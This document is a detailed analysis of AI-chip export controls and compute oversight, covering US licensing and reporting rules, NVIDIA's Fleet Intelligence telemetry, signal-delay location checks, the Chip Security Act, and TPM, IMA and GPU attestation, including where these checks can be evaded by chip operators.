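Breaking export rules carries much heavier penalties than breaking the 2023 order. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) explains that most US export controls impose strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing or intending it. Intentional violations carry heavier penalties and can lead to prosecution. The remote-access control is partly an exception, because whether a company needs a licence depends on what it knows. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty for each violation is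 $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a transaction involving several hundred AI servers, that would be a large sum even for a large operator. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

BIS's power to regulate computing as a service is in some doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law for this. BIS now presents the rule as a logical extension of existing controls. According to National Law Review, it maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice or with its grace period for existing services, which makes little sense if those services were already illegal. If a court rejected the rule, the controls on shipping chips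 would probably survive, since they rest on older and clearer powers. The operator's duty to seek permission when its customers change would be more vulnerable.

### Monthly reports on chip sales

The November rule also requires regular reports, but they concern sales. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that somebody will pass them on to China. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

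Law firms list different countries as covered by the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the five countries but adds that the rule restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries. The Emirates belong to one of those groups, which probably explains the difference.

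Chips can be sent to the five countries without a licence if the buyer or final user is American or has an American parent company, but BIS must receive a monthly report. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, the re-exporter or whoever transfers the chips within the country must file it. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia would therefore have to report only if it passed chips on itself. The exemption covers only delivery, so the company would still need permission to rent those chips to Chinese customers above the 12 million TPP limit.

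Export regulators have long used reports like this. The table compares the new one with three that were already in *Part 743*, the chapter of BIS's regulations on special reports.

| Goods | Who reports to BIS | Main contents | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computers sent to certain countries | Exporter | End user, carrier, quantity, performance, model and serial numbers | By the end of the month after export |
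| More than 100 thermal-imaging cameras, exported without an individual licence to certain countries | Exporter | Buyer or end user, quantity, model numbers, serial numbers if the cameras have them | Twice a year |
| Advanced chips made for "authorized" chip designers | The factory that makes them | Designer, a customer-vetting form, product names, quantity | Every quarter |
| AI chips for American-owned recipients in the five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Parties and their parent companies, destination, end users, product, TPP, quantity, date | By the first business day of the following month |

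The monthly report is the most frequent, and it addresses hidden ownership directly by naming parent companies. But National Law Review's list of its contents doesn't include serial numbers, which exporters of thermal cameras have to provide. If an official found a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, these reports alone would not show which shipment it came from. They also cover nothing after delivery, so on the ladder of disclosures they show only that the chips exist and where they were supposed to go.

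### What the provider's bill shows

A data centre can report more than an exporter because it deals with the customer for as long as the customer uses the chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check a developer's claims against those records. As enforcers, they could refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules.

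Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the case for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI Through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They borrowed the idea from banking rules, which require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. Their scheme would apply only above a set amount of computation, which the government would adjust as technology changed so that ordinary customers stayed exempt. They also considered it more precise than a ban on selling chips, because an exporter loses control of a chip once it is sold, while a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and stop the service at any time.

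The November rule gives foreign data centres parts of these roles. They must establish who owns their customers, and in some cases refuse service or seek a licence. But the rule concerns who the customer is and how many chips it can access. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to help identify developers of the most powerful models from any country, which requires providers to estimate how much computation a customer has used.

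The bill is a good place to start, because it already lists the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. A variation on the FLOP formula shows how many chip-hours a training run needs. The following figures are illustrative calculations, and no regulator has published them:

Chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40 percent utilisation. A cluster of 25,000 such chips would finish it in 116 days. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or under 12 days on the same cluster.

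The cloud company can't tell utilisation from the bill, and at these totals the difference between 30 and 50 percent matters. But it can still calculate the minimum number of chip-hours needed, because no chip exceeds its peak speed. Even at 100 percent utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP would require 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 million if the chips worked with 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. A customer billed for fewer than 1.4 million chip-hours can't have reached the EU threshold on this company's machines. The hospital used 576 chip-hours, so the company could rule it out immediately without looking at any letters. It could do the same for nearly all its other customers.

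A large bill proves much less than a small one. It shows that the customer paid for the chips, but a customer may reserve chips for months and leave many idle. The bill also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving one. Billing data can therefore rule out small customers with near certainty and identify large ones worth questioning. However, it rules out small customers only at one provider, and developers that own their data centres receive no bill.

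### Figures without an independent check

The European notification starts from the developer's own calculation of training compute. The Commission can demand documents and examine the model, including its source code if necessary. An expert who knew the model's size and had access to its training data could notice a total that was far too low. But the expert would still rely on the developer's account of how long training lasted and how much data it used, with no measurement from the chips to check it against.

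The American system relies on what companies declare. The customer declares who owns it, the data centre records the declaration, and the supplier keeps evidence that the data centre asked. Each company can face penalties for ignoring warning signs, so it has good reason to check public company registers and question unlikely answers. Those checks should catch careless concealment, but they are weaker against a shell company with convincing papers. They also can't reveal how many chips the customer really uses if the data centre is helping to hide the number.

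The United States previously had an arrangement with closer supervision, under which foreign data centres could apply for advance approval to receive AI chips as "validated end users". The trade publication Capacity reported that approved data centres had to submit periodic reports and accept on-site inspections. BIS also required approved companies operating in many countries to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. The November rule abolished this authorisation for data centres, although a general programme of the same name continues. Participation was voluntary and the inspections did not amount to continuous monitoring, but they let officials compare the hardware with the paperwork.

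Malaysia may soon require data centres to disclose different information, namely their GPU imports and power use. So far the only source is a November 2026 report in The Vanguard USA of a statement by the country's trade minister. Power use would be a valuable addition because it could be checked against the electricity company's own records.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia declares that a Chinese customer has access to 700 H100s, just under the American limit, when the customer actually has access to 1,400. The undeclared chips would use about 0.9 megawatts, since an eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts. That would stand out on a small building's electricity bill, but in a 100-megawatt data centre it could easily pass for ordinary variation. An official there would need records from the servers themselves to find the other 700 chips, and neither the AI Act nor the November rule requires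 such records.

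## Software on the host that collects and sends reports

NVIDIA already offers software that keeps such records. Its free Fleet Intelligence service lets a company monitor all its AI chips from one website, even if they are in several countries. A reporting agent on each server sends readings to the service. NVIDIA built it to help engineers find overheated, faulty or idle chips. Since November 2026, it has also been part of NVIDIA's effort to show the US government where its chips are.

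### Installing the agent

To enrol its server near Dublin, the hospital's cloud company would follow the steps in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. An administrator logs in to the company's account on NVIDIA's customer portal and opens a wizard for adding a machine, which gives instructions for downloading the agent as an ordinary Linux package. A data centre that uses Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can install the agent through Kubernetes instead. The administrator then creates an enrolment token, a code with an expiry date that the website displays only once. A command containing this token links the server to the company's account, and the server appears in the list of machines one to five minutes later.

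The list first shows the server's location as "Unassigned". The administrator can then assign it to a "compute zone", which may represent a data centre, a state or a country. Because the administrator chooses this label, the dashboard would still show the server under Ireland if somebody moved it out of the country without changing the label.

NVIDIA offers the service to cloud tenants as well as chip owners and operators. The hospital could in principle install the agent on its rented server. The readings would then go to the developer's account, and the cloud company might never see them.

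### What the agent reads

A reading from the chip passes through several layers of software before it leaves the server, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. The driver, which lets the operating system control the chip, obtains the reading from the hardware. A monitoring tool called Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects it through a software library, and the agent gets it from DCGM. The agent gets information about the rest of the host directly from the operating system. If DCGM stops working, the agent loses many of its chip readings but can still report on the host.

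| Source | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use, fault codes |
| Links between chips and between servers | Condition of the links, errors |
| Operating system | Use of the main processor, memory, disk and network; system version and libraries |
| Supporting software | Versions of the driver and of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming its chips); containers |

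This list doesn't include running processes. NVIDIA (2026) doesn't mention them in its summary of the agent's April version, and it describes no source-code package whose stated purpose is to list processes. The packages handle tasks such as enrolment, integrity checks, machine information and data export.

The summary mentions containers, which are programs packaged together with the files they need. AI jobs often run in them. NVIDIA lists containers on the same line as drivers and network equipment, which suggests that the agent checks whether the container software is working. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether the agent also records each container's name. If the hospital had named its container "discharge-letters-training", recording that name would reveal more about the job than any temperature reading would.

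An operator can find out exactly what the agent collects, because the source code is public and the agent can write its output to a local file. What it collects may change between versions. The agent builds on an older open-source monitor called GPUd, and its code includes a registry that controls which monitoring components are active.

The agent gathers readings continuously, and NVIDIA describes the data as near real time. It uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and less than 1 percent of the processor's time, so operators have little reason to refuse it because of the resources it uses. Once a day, or on request, the service also runs a signed integrity check, but only on NVIDIA's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent can monitor the H100, which belongs to the older Hopper generation, but can't run this check on it.

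The service keeps data for 365 days by default, which is long enough to cover the 116-day training run in the earlier calculation. But the customer can change the setting, so an operator with something to hide could choose a shorter period unless a regulator or NVIDIA required a minimum.

Even without program names, someone with access to the cloud company's account might be able to tell that the hospital's server was training a model. The readings include power, temperature and memory use, which are among the inputs to the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. How reliably someone could detect training from them would depend partly on how often the agent takes each reading.

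An operator needs a different kind of tool to learn which AI software is running. *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory*, a post dated 11 November 2026 in NVIDIA's *Data Center / Cloud* blog listing, is for teams that run AI workloads through Dynamo, Kubeflow or Slurm. According to its opening, these teams need visibility beyond the platform to track what actually runs.

An inventory at run time has to examine the software the machine is executing, because job records can miss some programs. Slurm, a scheduler that queues users' jobs and assigns them to servers, records the job that the user submitted. But that job can start other programs, and somebody may start a program on the server without going through Slurm.

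*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) describes a similar division among NVIDIA's products. DCGM diagnoses individual machines, Base Command schedules jobs and organises datasets, and the new service, Fleet Intelligence, combines hardware readings from many sites. A regulator that wanted the names of jobs or programs would need data from a scheduler or an inventory tool. NVIDIA's new requirement for foreign cloud companies covers only Fleet Intelligence.

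### Who sees the data

News reports conflict on whether NVIDIA receives the readings. NVIDIA says the agent streams them to a cloud service it manages. Jacobs concludes that the company can see whether its chips turn up in places where they aren't allowed. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia".

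The most likely explanation is that NVIDIA stores the data on its customers' behalf. The readings go to NVIDIA's servers, but they appear in the customer's account, and the customer's administrators decide what to do with them. NVIDIA described the telemetry as "customer managed" when it previewed the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. If so, TechCrunch is right that NVIDIA gets no regular report on where each customer's chips are, but wrong if it means the data never reaches NVIDIA's computers.

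NVIDIA gathers anonymous signals about faults from all installations and plans to use them to predict when parts will fail. A separate NVIDIA service receives the measurements for the integrity check and returns a pass or a fail. Inspecting the agent's code wouldn't show whether NVIDIA's staff could open a customer's account, for example under a court order, because that depends on the company's contracts and internal controls.

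The agent can also work without NVIDIA's cloud, and sending data off the host is optional. An operator can keep the readings in local files, make them available to its own monitoring software, or export them to any service that accepts OpenTelemetry, a common format for this kind of data. A regulator could run such a service and receive readings straight from the hosts, but nobody has announced a plan to do this.

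NVIDIA's plan for US audits gives the operator a much larger role. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the company's description of a tool with which customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says NVIDIA does the verifying, but in the company's quoted description, customers do it.

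If the audits work as that wording suggests, the official receives an operator report based on device reports. The service already lets customers download their inventory as a CSV file, which anyone can edit. A careful auditor would therefore want to see the dashboard too, or have NVIDIA confirm the figures.

### From optional tool to condition of business

NVIDIA previewed the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". It also had a product page at the time for "GPU Health", which had matching features and was probably an earlier name for the same software. Jacobs judged the tool unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator could decline to install it.

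The service became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates NVIDIA's technical announcement to 11 May, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported on 13 May that the service was free. The American cloud company Lambda and the data-centre operator IREN had tried it before release. Participation was still voluntary.

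That changed first in South-East Asia. On 6 November, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware reports that partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It wasn't clear whether existing partners would have to enrol.

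On 30 November NVIDIA announced a wider expansion of its compliance programmes, under which it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers. NVIDIA also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. The next day its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress about how NVIDIA's chips had reached China.

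The company said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a figure The Standard also reports. A single data centre needed about that many H100s to reach the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The figure shows that the software works on a large scale, but it does not measure the proportion of exported chips covered.

No law requires a neocloud to install the agent. NVIDIA has power over neoclouds because they have nothing to rent out without chips. The threat of losing chips could be more persuasive than a fine, and NVIDIA can use it in countries where American officials have no authority. But NVIDIA also makes money from every customer it might have to refuse. TechRadar notes that the company hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties, and TecnoAndroid adds that it gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would check locations during audits.

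The requirement also leaves out many chip owners. The hospital's server near Dublin will probably need the agent if the hospital rents it from a European AI specialist, but the announcement doesn't apply to servers rented from the Irish branch of an American cloud company, or to a foreign university that owns its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, points to particular consequences for NVIDIA's partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore, two of the countries covered by the November export rule.

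### Locating a chip by signal delay

A compute zone shows only where the operator claims a server is. An inspector can test this claim with the signal-delay check that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which the chip sends signed answers to a trusted server in a known place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls such a server a "landmark".

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

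Maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If it takes 1 millisecond, the limit is 100 kilometres. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, so an inspector who suspected a dedicated radio link would use limits of 1,500 and 150 kilometres instead.

The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, provided the key stays inside the chip. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. An answer in 40 milliseconds wouldn't prove that the chip was in China, since a busy network could cause the same delay.

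The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side. Replies are slowed because cables rarely follow a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. Inspectors can narrow the area by using several landmarks, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

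GPS would be less reliable than a delay check, because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A delay check also reveals less, because it gives an area rather than an exact position and doesn't expose the data on the chip.

Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. IAPS estimates that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost might be lower, since a demonstration with H100s used servers that Google already rents out.

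NVIDIA seems to have developed a version of this. Exame, citing a Reuters report from December 2025, says the time a chip took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers could be used to estimate which country it was in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported at the time that NVIDIA had demonstrated the feature only confidentially and hadn't formally confirmed it.

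If the agent on the host measures the delay and reports the result, the owner of the host may be able to change the number. To fake a delay measured by NVIDIA's server, the owner would have to speed up the signal itself. The server also needs the chip's signature, because otherwise another machine in the right country could answer.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn this kind of check into a legal duty. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, manufacturers would also have to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips. The Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

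The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

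Eastland describes the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department accepts inventory monitoring, a manufacturer might comply by using software like Fleet Intelligence, without measuring where a chip is. If the department requires location tracking, manufacturers will probably need signal-delay checks and a network of landmarks.

Chip companies opposed the bill at first. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical feasibility study before any legislation. Critics also objected to the 2025 text's deadline of 180 days after enactment, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

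The bill's supporters answer that the chips don't need a new design. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, pointed to NVIDIA documentation showing that the chips already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimated that NVIDIA could introduce location checks in as little as six months. NVIDIA has since made a chip-monitoring tool compulsory for some customers, which weakens the industry's case. The requirement is good evidence that inventory monitoring is practical, but no one has yet publicly tested signal-delay checks on anything close to 100,000 chips.

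### The dispute over backdoors

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of NVIDIA's chips because they feared a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a system. Transformer suggests that the proposed location-tracking law contributed to their concern. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" for turning them off remotely, and argued that adding either would be a bad idea.

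NVIDIA repeated the denial when it previewed the monitoring software and added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. Fleet Intelligence is compatible with that statement because a program that the customer installs on the host does the reporting. NVIDIA describes this agent as read-only, meaning it can't change the host's configuration. A signal-delay check doesn't require a backdoor either, since the chip only has to answer a message and sign its reply.

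These answers address concerns about control better than concerns about observation. A foreign government can read the agent's source code to confirm that it doesn't turn off chips, but it can't inspect NVIDIA's cloud service in the same way. It may also object to an American company storing a year of readings from its data centres, even if the software can't control the chips. The tool went from optional to compulsory within a year, which gives such a government some reason to worry about what NVIDIA or the United States might require next.

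Transformer also reports the argument that mandatory tracking could push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips American checks would not cover. In September 2025, Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale. As long as that gap remains, most customers have a strong reason to accept the monitoring.

### US agencies that report their own software

The closest working example of hosts reporting their software to a government body is the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The programme, which is unrelated to AI chips, gives civilian federal agencies tools for finding the hardware and software on their networks. Each agency sees the results on its own dashboard, and the data also feeds a federal dashboard.

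CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01, issued in October 2022, set a timetable that agencies had to meet by April 2023. Every seven days, an agency had to search its network automatically for connected devices. Every 14 days, it had to begin a closer examination of every device found, including laptops used off-site. This examination identified each device's operating system and applications and checked for outdated versions, missing updates and unsafe settings. The results had to reach the agency's dashboard within 72 hours. If CISA requested an extra scan, the agency had to be able to start it within 72 hours.

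The directive allowed agencies to use either an agent on the host or a scanner that logged in over the network. Both can list the applications on a host, which Fleet Intelligence doesn't appear to do. But the list is meant for finding software that attackers could exploit, so it doesn't need to show what anyone uses an application for.

A scan every two weeks can also miss short jobs. Suppose this system covered the hospital's server, and the hospital installed its training software for the three-day job and removed it right after. If each scan were instantaneous and the job started at a random time, the chance of a scan during those three days would be 3 in 14, or about 21 percent. Software left on the server would appear in the next successful scan, but the scan wouldn't show when the hospital had used it.

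The programme has struggled to collect complete data even though the government owns the machines and can give orders to the people who run them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in 2020 at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. All three had generally installed the tools, but none had effectively implemented all the key requirements. The contractors who set up the tools hadn't always provided unique identifying information for each device, so the tools couldn't count the hardware accurately.

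That audit came before the 2022 directive, so it doesn't show how complete the later scans were, but it is evidence that counting can go wrong even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The unique identifiers that nvidia-smi prints would help an official avoid counting the same AI chip twice, but the total would still leave out any server where nobody had installed the agent.

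## How a machine proves that its report is true

A reporting agent can only pass on what the operating system gives it, and whoever runs the server controls the operating system. Suppose the operator in Malaysia wants to report only 700 of its 1,400 H100s. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so an engineer could change it to leave out half the chips on every server, install the changed version and send reports in the normal format. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because encryption doesn't check whether the figures are true. A regulator would need evidence about the software that produced the report, from hardware that the operator can't easily reprogram.

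Attestation is meant to supply evidence that a machine's report is true. On an ordinary server, it usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs statements about what the machine has loaded.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a TPM. The chip has 24 numbered registers and several private keys, which never leave it if it works as designed. The manufacturer can certify one key, the endorsement key, to show that the TPM is genuine. Another, the attestation key, signs the contents of the registers.

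A server starts in stages. Its firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one. The TPM then updates a register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of component)

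Software can change the register only by adding another hash in this way, so it can't write a value of its choice. A restart sets the register back to its starting value.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit numbers and a simpler rule. The rule multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's hash and keeps the last three digits. Somebody then changes the bootloader, which changes its hash from 87 to 530.

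| Stage | Original hash | Register | Hash after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 87 | 971 | 530 | 414 |
| Kernel | 655 | 452 | 655 | 553 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 452 to 553. The altered bootloader could submit a false hash for the kernel, but by then the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own hash. With this simple rule, the altered bootloader could still bring the register back to 452 by submitting 554 for the kernel. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to calculate such a number, and there are too many possibilities to guess.

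A verifier, which is a program on somebody else's computer, can then check the machine from a distance:

1. The verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number. The result is called a quote.
3. The machine sends the quote and a log of every component it measured.
4. The verifier checks the signature, repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the signed value.
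5. If the two match, the verifier looks up each hash in the log on a list of known-good values.

The random number stops an operator from replaying a quote that it saved before changing the software. The log comes from the untrusted machine, but the value computed from an altered log will not match the signed value.

The TPM can also make a report's signature depend on this check. Sasaki and colleagues explain that it can "seal" data, releasing it only while the registers hold agreed values. If a reporting agent needed a sealed key to sign its reports, a server that started with the wrong bootloader couldn't produce a valid signature.

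Keylime's *Attestation Security* gives the example of a chain in which a management controller on the motherboard loads the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. If somebody has replaced the code at the start of the chain, every later measurement may be false.

### Measuring programs on Linux

Measured boot ends with the kernel, but the reporting agent starts afterwards. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which *PDRIMA* (2025) traces back to 2004, continues the chain. When somebody starts a program, the kernel hashes its file, adds the hash to a log and updates a TPM register. A chip reading from Fleet Intelligence passes through the agent, DCGM and the driver, so the verifier would have to recognise all three for the reading to be credible.

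Keylime is open-source software that automates these checks. An agent on the server collects the IMA log and the quotes, and a registrar confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. A verifier then compares the log with a policy, which is essentially a list of approved hashes. According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single measured file that isn't on the list puts the server into a failed state.

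In tests described in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime could detect a violation in under a second and then cut the server off by revoking its network and disk encryption keys. The paper also reports that IMA caused no noticeable slowdown in compiling the Linux kernel, a task that opens a great many files.

Schear, Cable and colleagues built Keylime for cloud customers who would otherwise have to trust their provider completely. A regulator would instead use it to check on the provider, which is harder because the provider installs the software and keeps the server in its building.

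### Updates that look like attacks

A list of approved hashes goes out of date whenever the software changes. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that a machine will fail attestation after a kernel or system update if its policy was generated from its state before the update. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) points out that the verifier can't tell whether an unfamiliar hash comes from an attack or a legitimate update.

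Ruffin and colleagues tested this with Keylime and IMA. Sasaki and colleagues report that unexpected operating-system updates caused attestation to fail on honest machines. Their summary gives no rate, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect from 1,000 servers. A strict regime could also encourage operators to delay security updates so that their machines keep passing.

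One remedy is to check signatures as well as hashes. The 2021 paper proposes that updates include digital signatures for the files they change, so that the verifier can accept a new file from a publisher it trusts. *Kettle* (2026), a system for proving how software was built, lists a set of approved measurements for each signed release, so a verifier can accept a given version or any later one.

Both work well for software with a publisher and a release schedule, such as a reporting agent. They are much less suited to AI research, where developers may change their training code several times a day. Nobody outside the hospital has approved its script for fine-tuning on discharge letters, and a regulator is unlikely to want to approve every such script in advance. It is more practical to attest a small, stable monitoring program and let the rest of the software change.

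### What the program log misses

Even a current list only shows which files the machine has loaded. IMA hashes a program's file when the program starts and doesn't check its memory afterwards. *TPM-Attest* (2026) explains that IMA therefore can't detect code injected into a running program. *PDRIMA* adds that IMA and its extensions depend on an uncompromised kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can undermine the measurements.

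The log is also a poor record of use. Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, wrote to the mailing list of the Linux developers who maintain IMA that it records each file only once until the machine restarts. If the hospital ran the same program in March and again in June, the log might contain a single entry. Wang also described how an attacker could exploit this by running a program in a folder that Keylime's policy ignores, then moving it to another folder on the same filesystem. IMA treats the program as a file it has already measured, so it doesn't log later runs.

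The other problem Wang raises is that IMA can miss scripts. IMA can measure a script that a user starts directly, but if the user starts the Python interpreter and gives it the script's name, IMA measures only the interpreter. The hospital's training script and the billing office's spreadsheet script would then leave the same hash in the log, just as both appear as "python" in a list of running programs.

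IMA can be set to measure every file that a program reads, but Wang suspected that this would be unmanageable and unbearably slow. The kernel-compiling test is some evidence that it wouldn't be too slow, because it measured every file that the administrator's account read. But compiling a kernel is very different from reading a large training dataset. The log would also fill with hashes of data files that aren't on anyone's list. Wang thought the only reasonable solution was for interpreters to signal to IMA which files contain code.

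Some researchers are trying to attest a program's behaviour directly. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on the integrity of running programs, describes control-flow attestation, which checks the order in which a program carries out its instructions, and data-flow attestation, which checks how data moves through it. These methods can reveal that an attacker has made a legitimate program do something its author didn't intend, but a prohibited training run that worked as its author intended would pass both checks.

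### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

An AI chip runs its own firmware, so it needs its own attestation. NVIDIA documents little of how this works, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) works out much of it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key. A verifier first checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the host supplies a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the others have been revoked.

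The chip then returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads the approved values for that version of the driver and firmware from NVIDIA and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper, the H100's generation, as the first GPU family to support this. An H100 can produce an attestation report, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't run its check on Hopper chips. NVIDIA makes the chip, issues its identity and publishes the approved values. In Fleet Intelligence, it also uses its own servers to compare the chip's measurements with those values and decide whether the chip passes. This might satisfy an American regulator, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept it.

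Passing an attestation check is good evidence that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. It gives no information about the workload, because the firmware and configuration can be identical whether the chip is fine-tuning a model on discharge letters, taking part in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run or doing nothing. A pass does make the chip's power and utilisation readings more believable when they leave the chip, but software on the host can still change them before they reach the regulator.

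### Confidential computing

NVIDIA developed GPU attestation as part of confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is using it. Cloud customers usually work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the cloud company's server. The server's processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software doesn't have. AMD and Intel both make processors that do this, and NVIDIA's GPU protection requires one, as Gu and colleagues note.

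*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how the protection extends to AI chips. The system encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same server. A verifier checks a signed statement about the virtual machine and another about the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only if both are valid. The customer's data and the model's weights then stay protected from the cloud company throughout the job.

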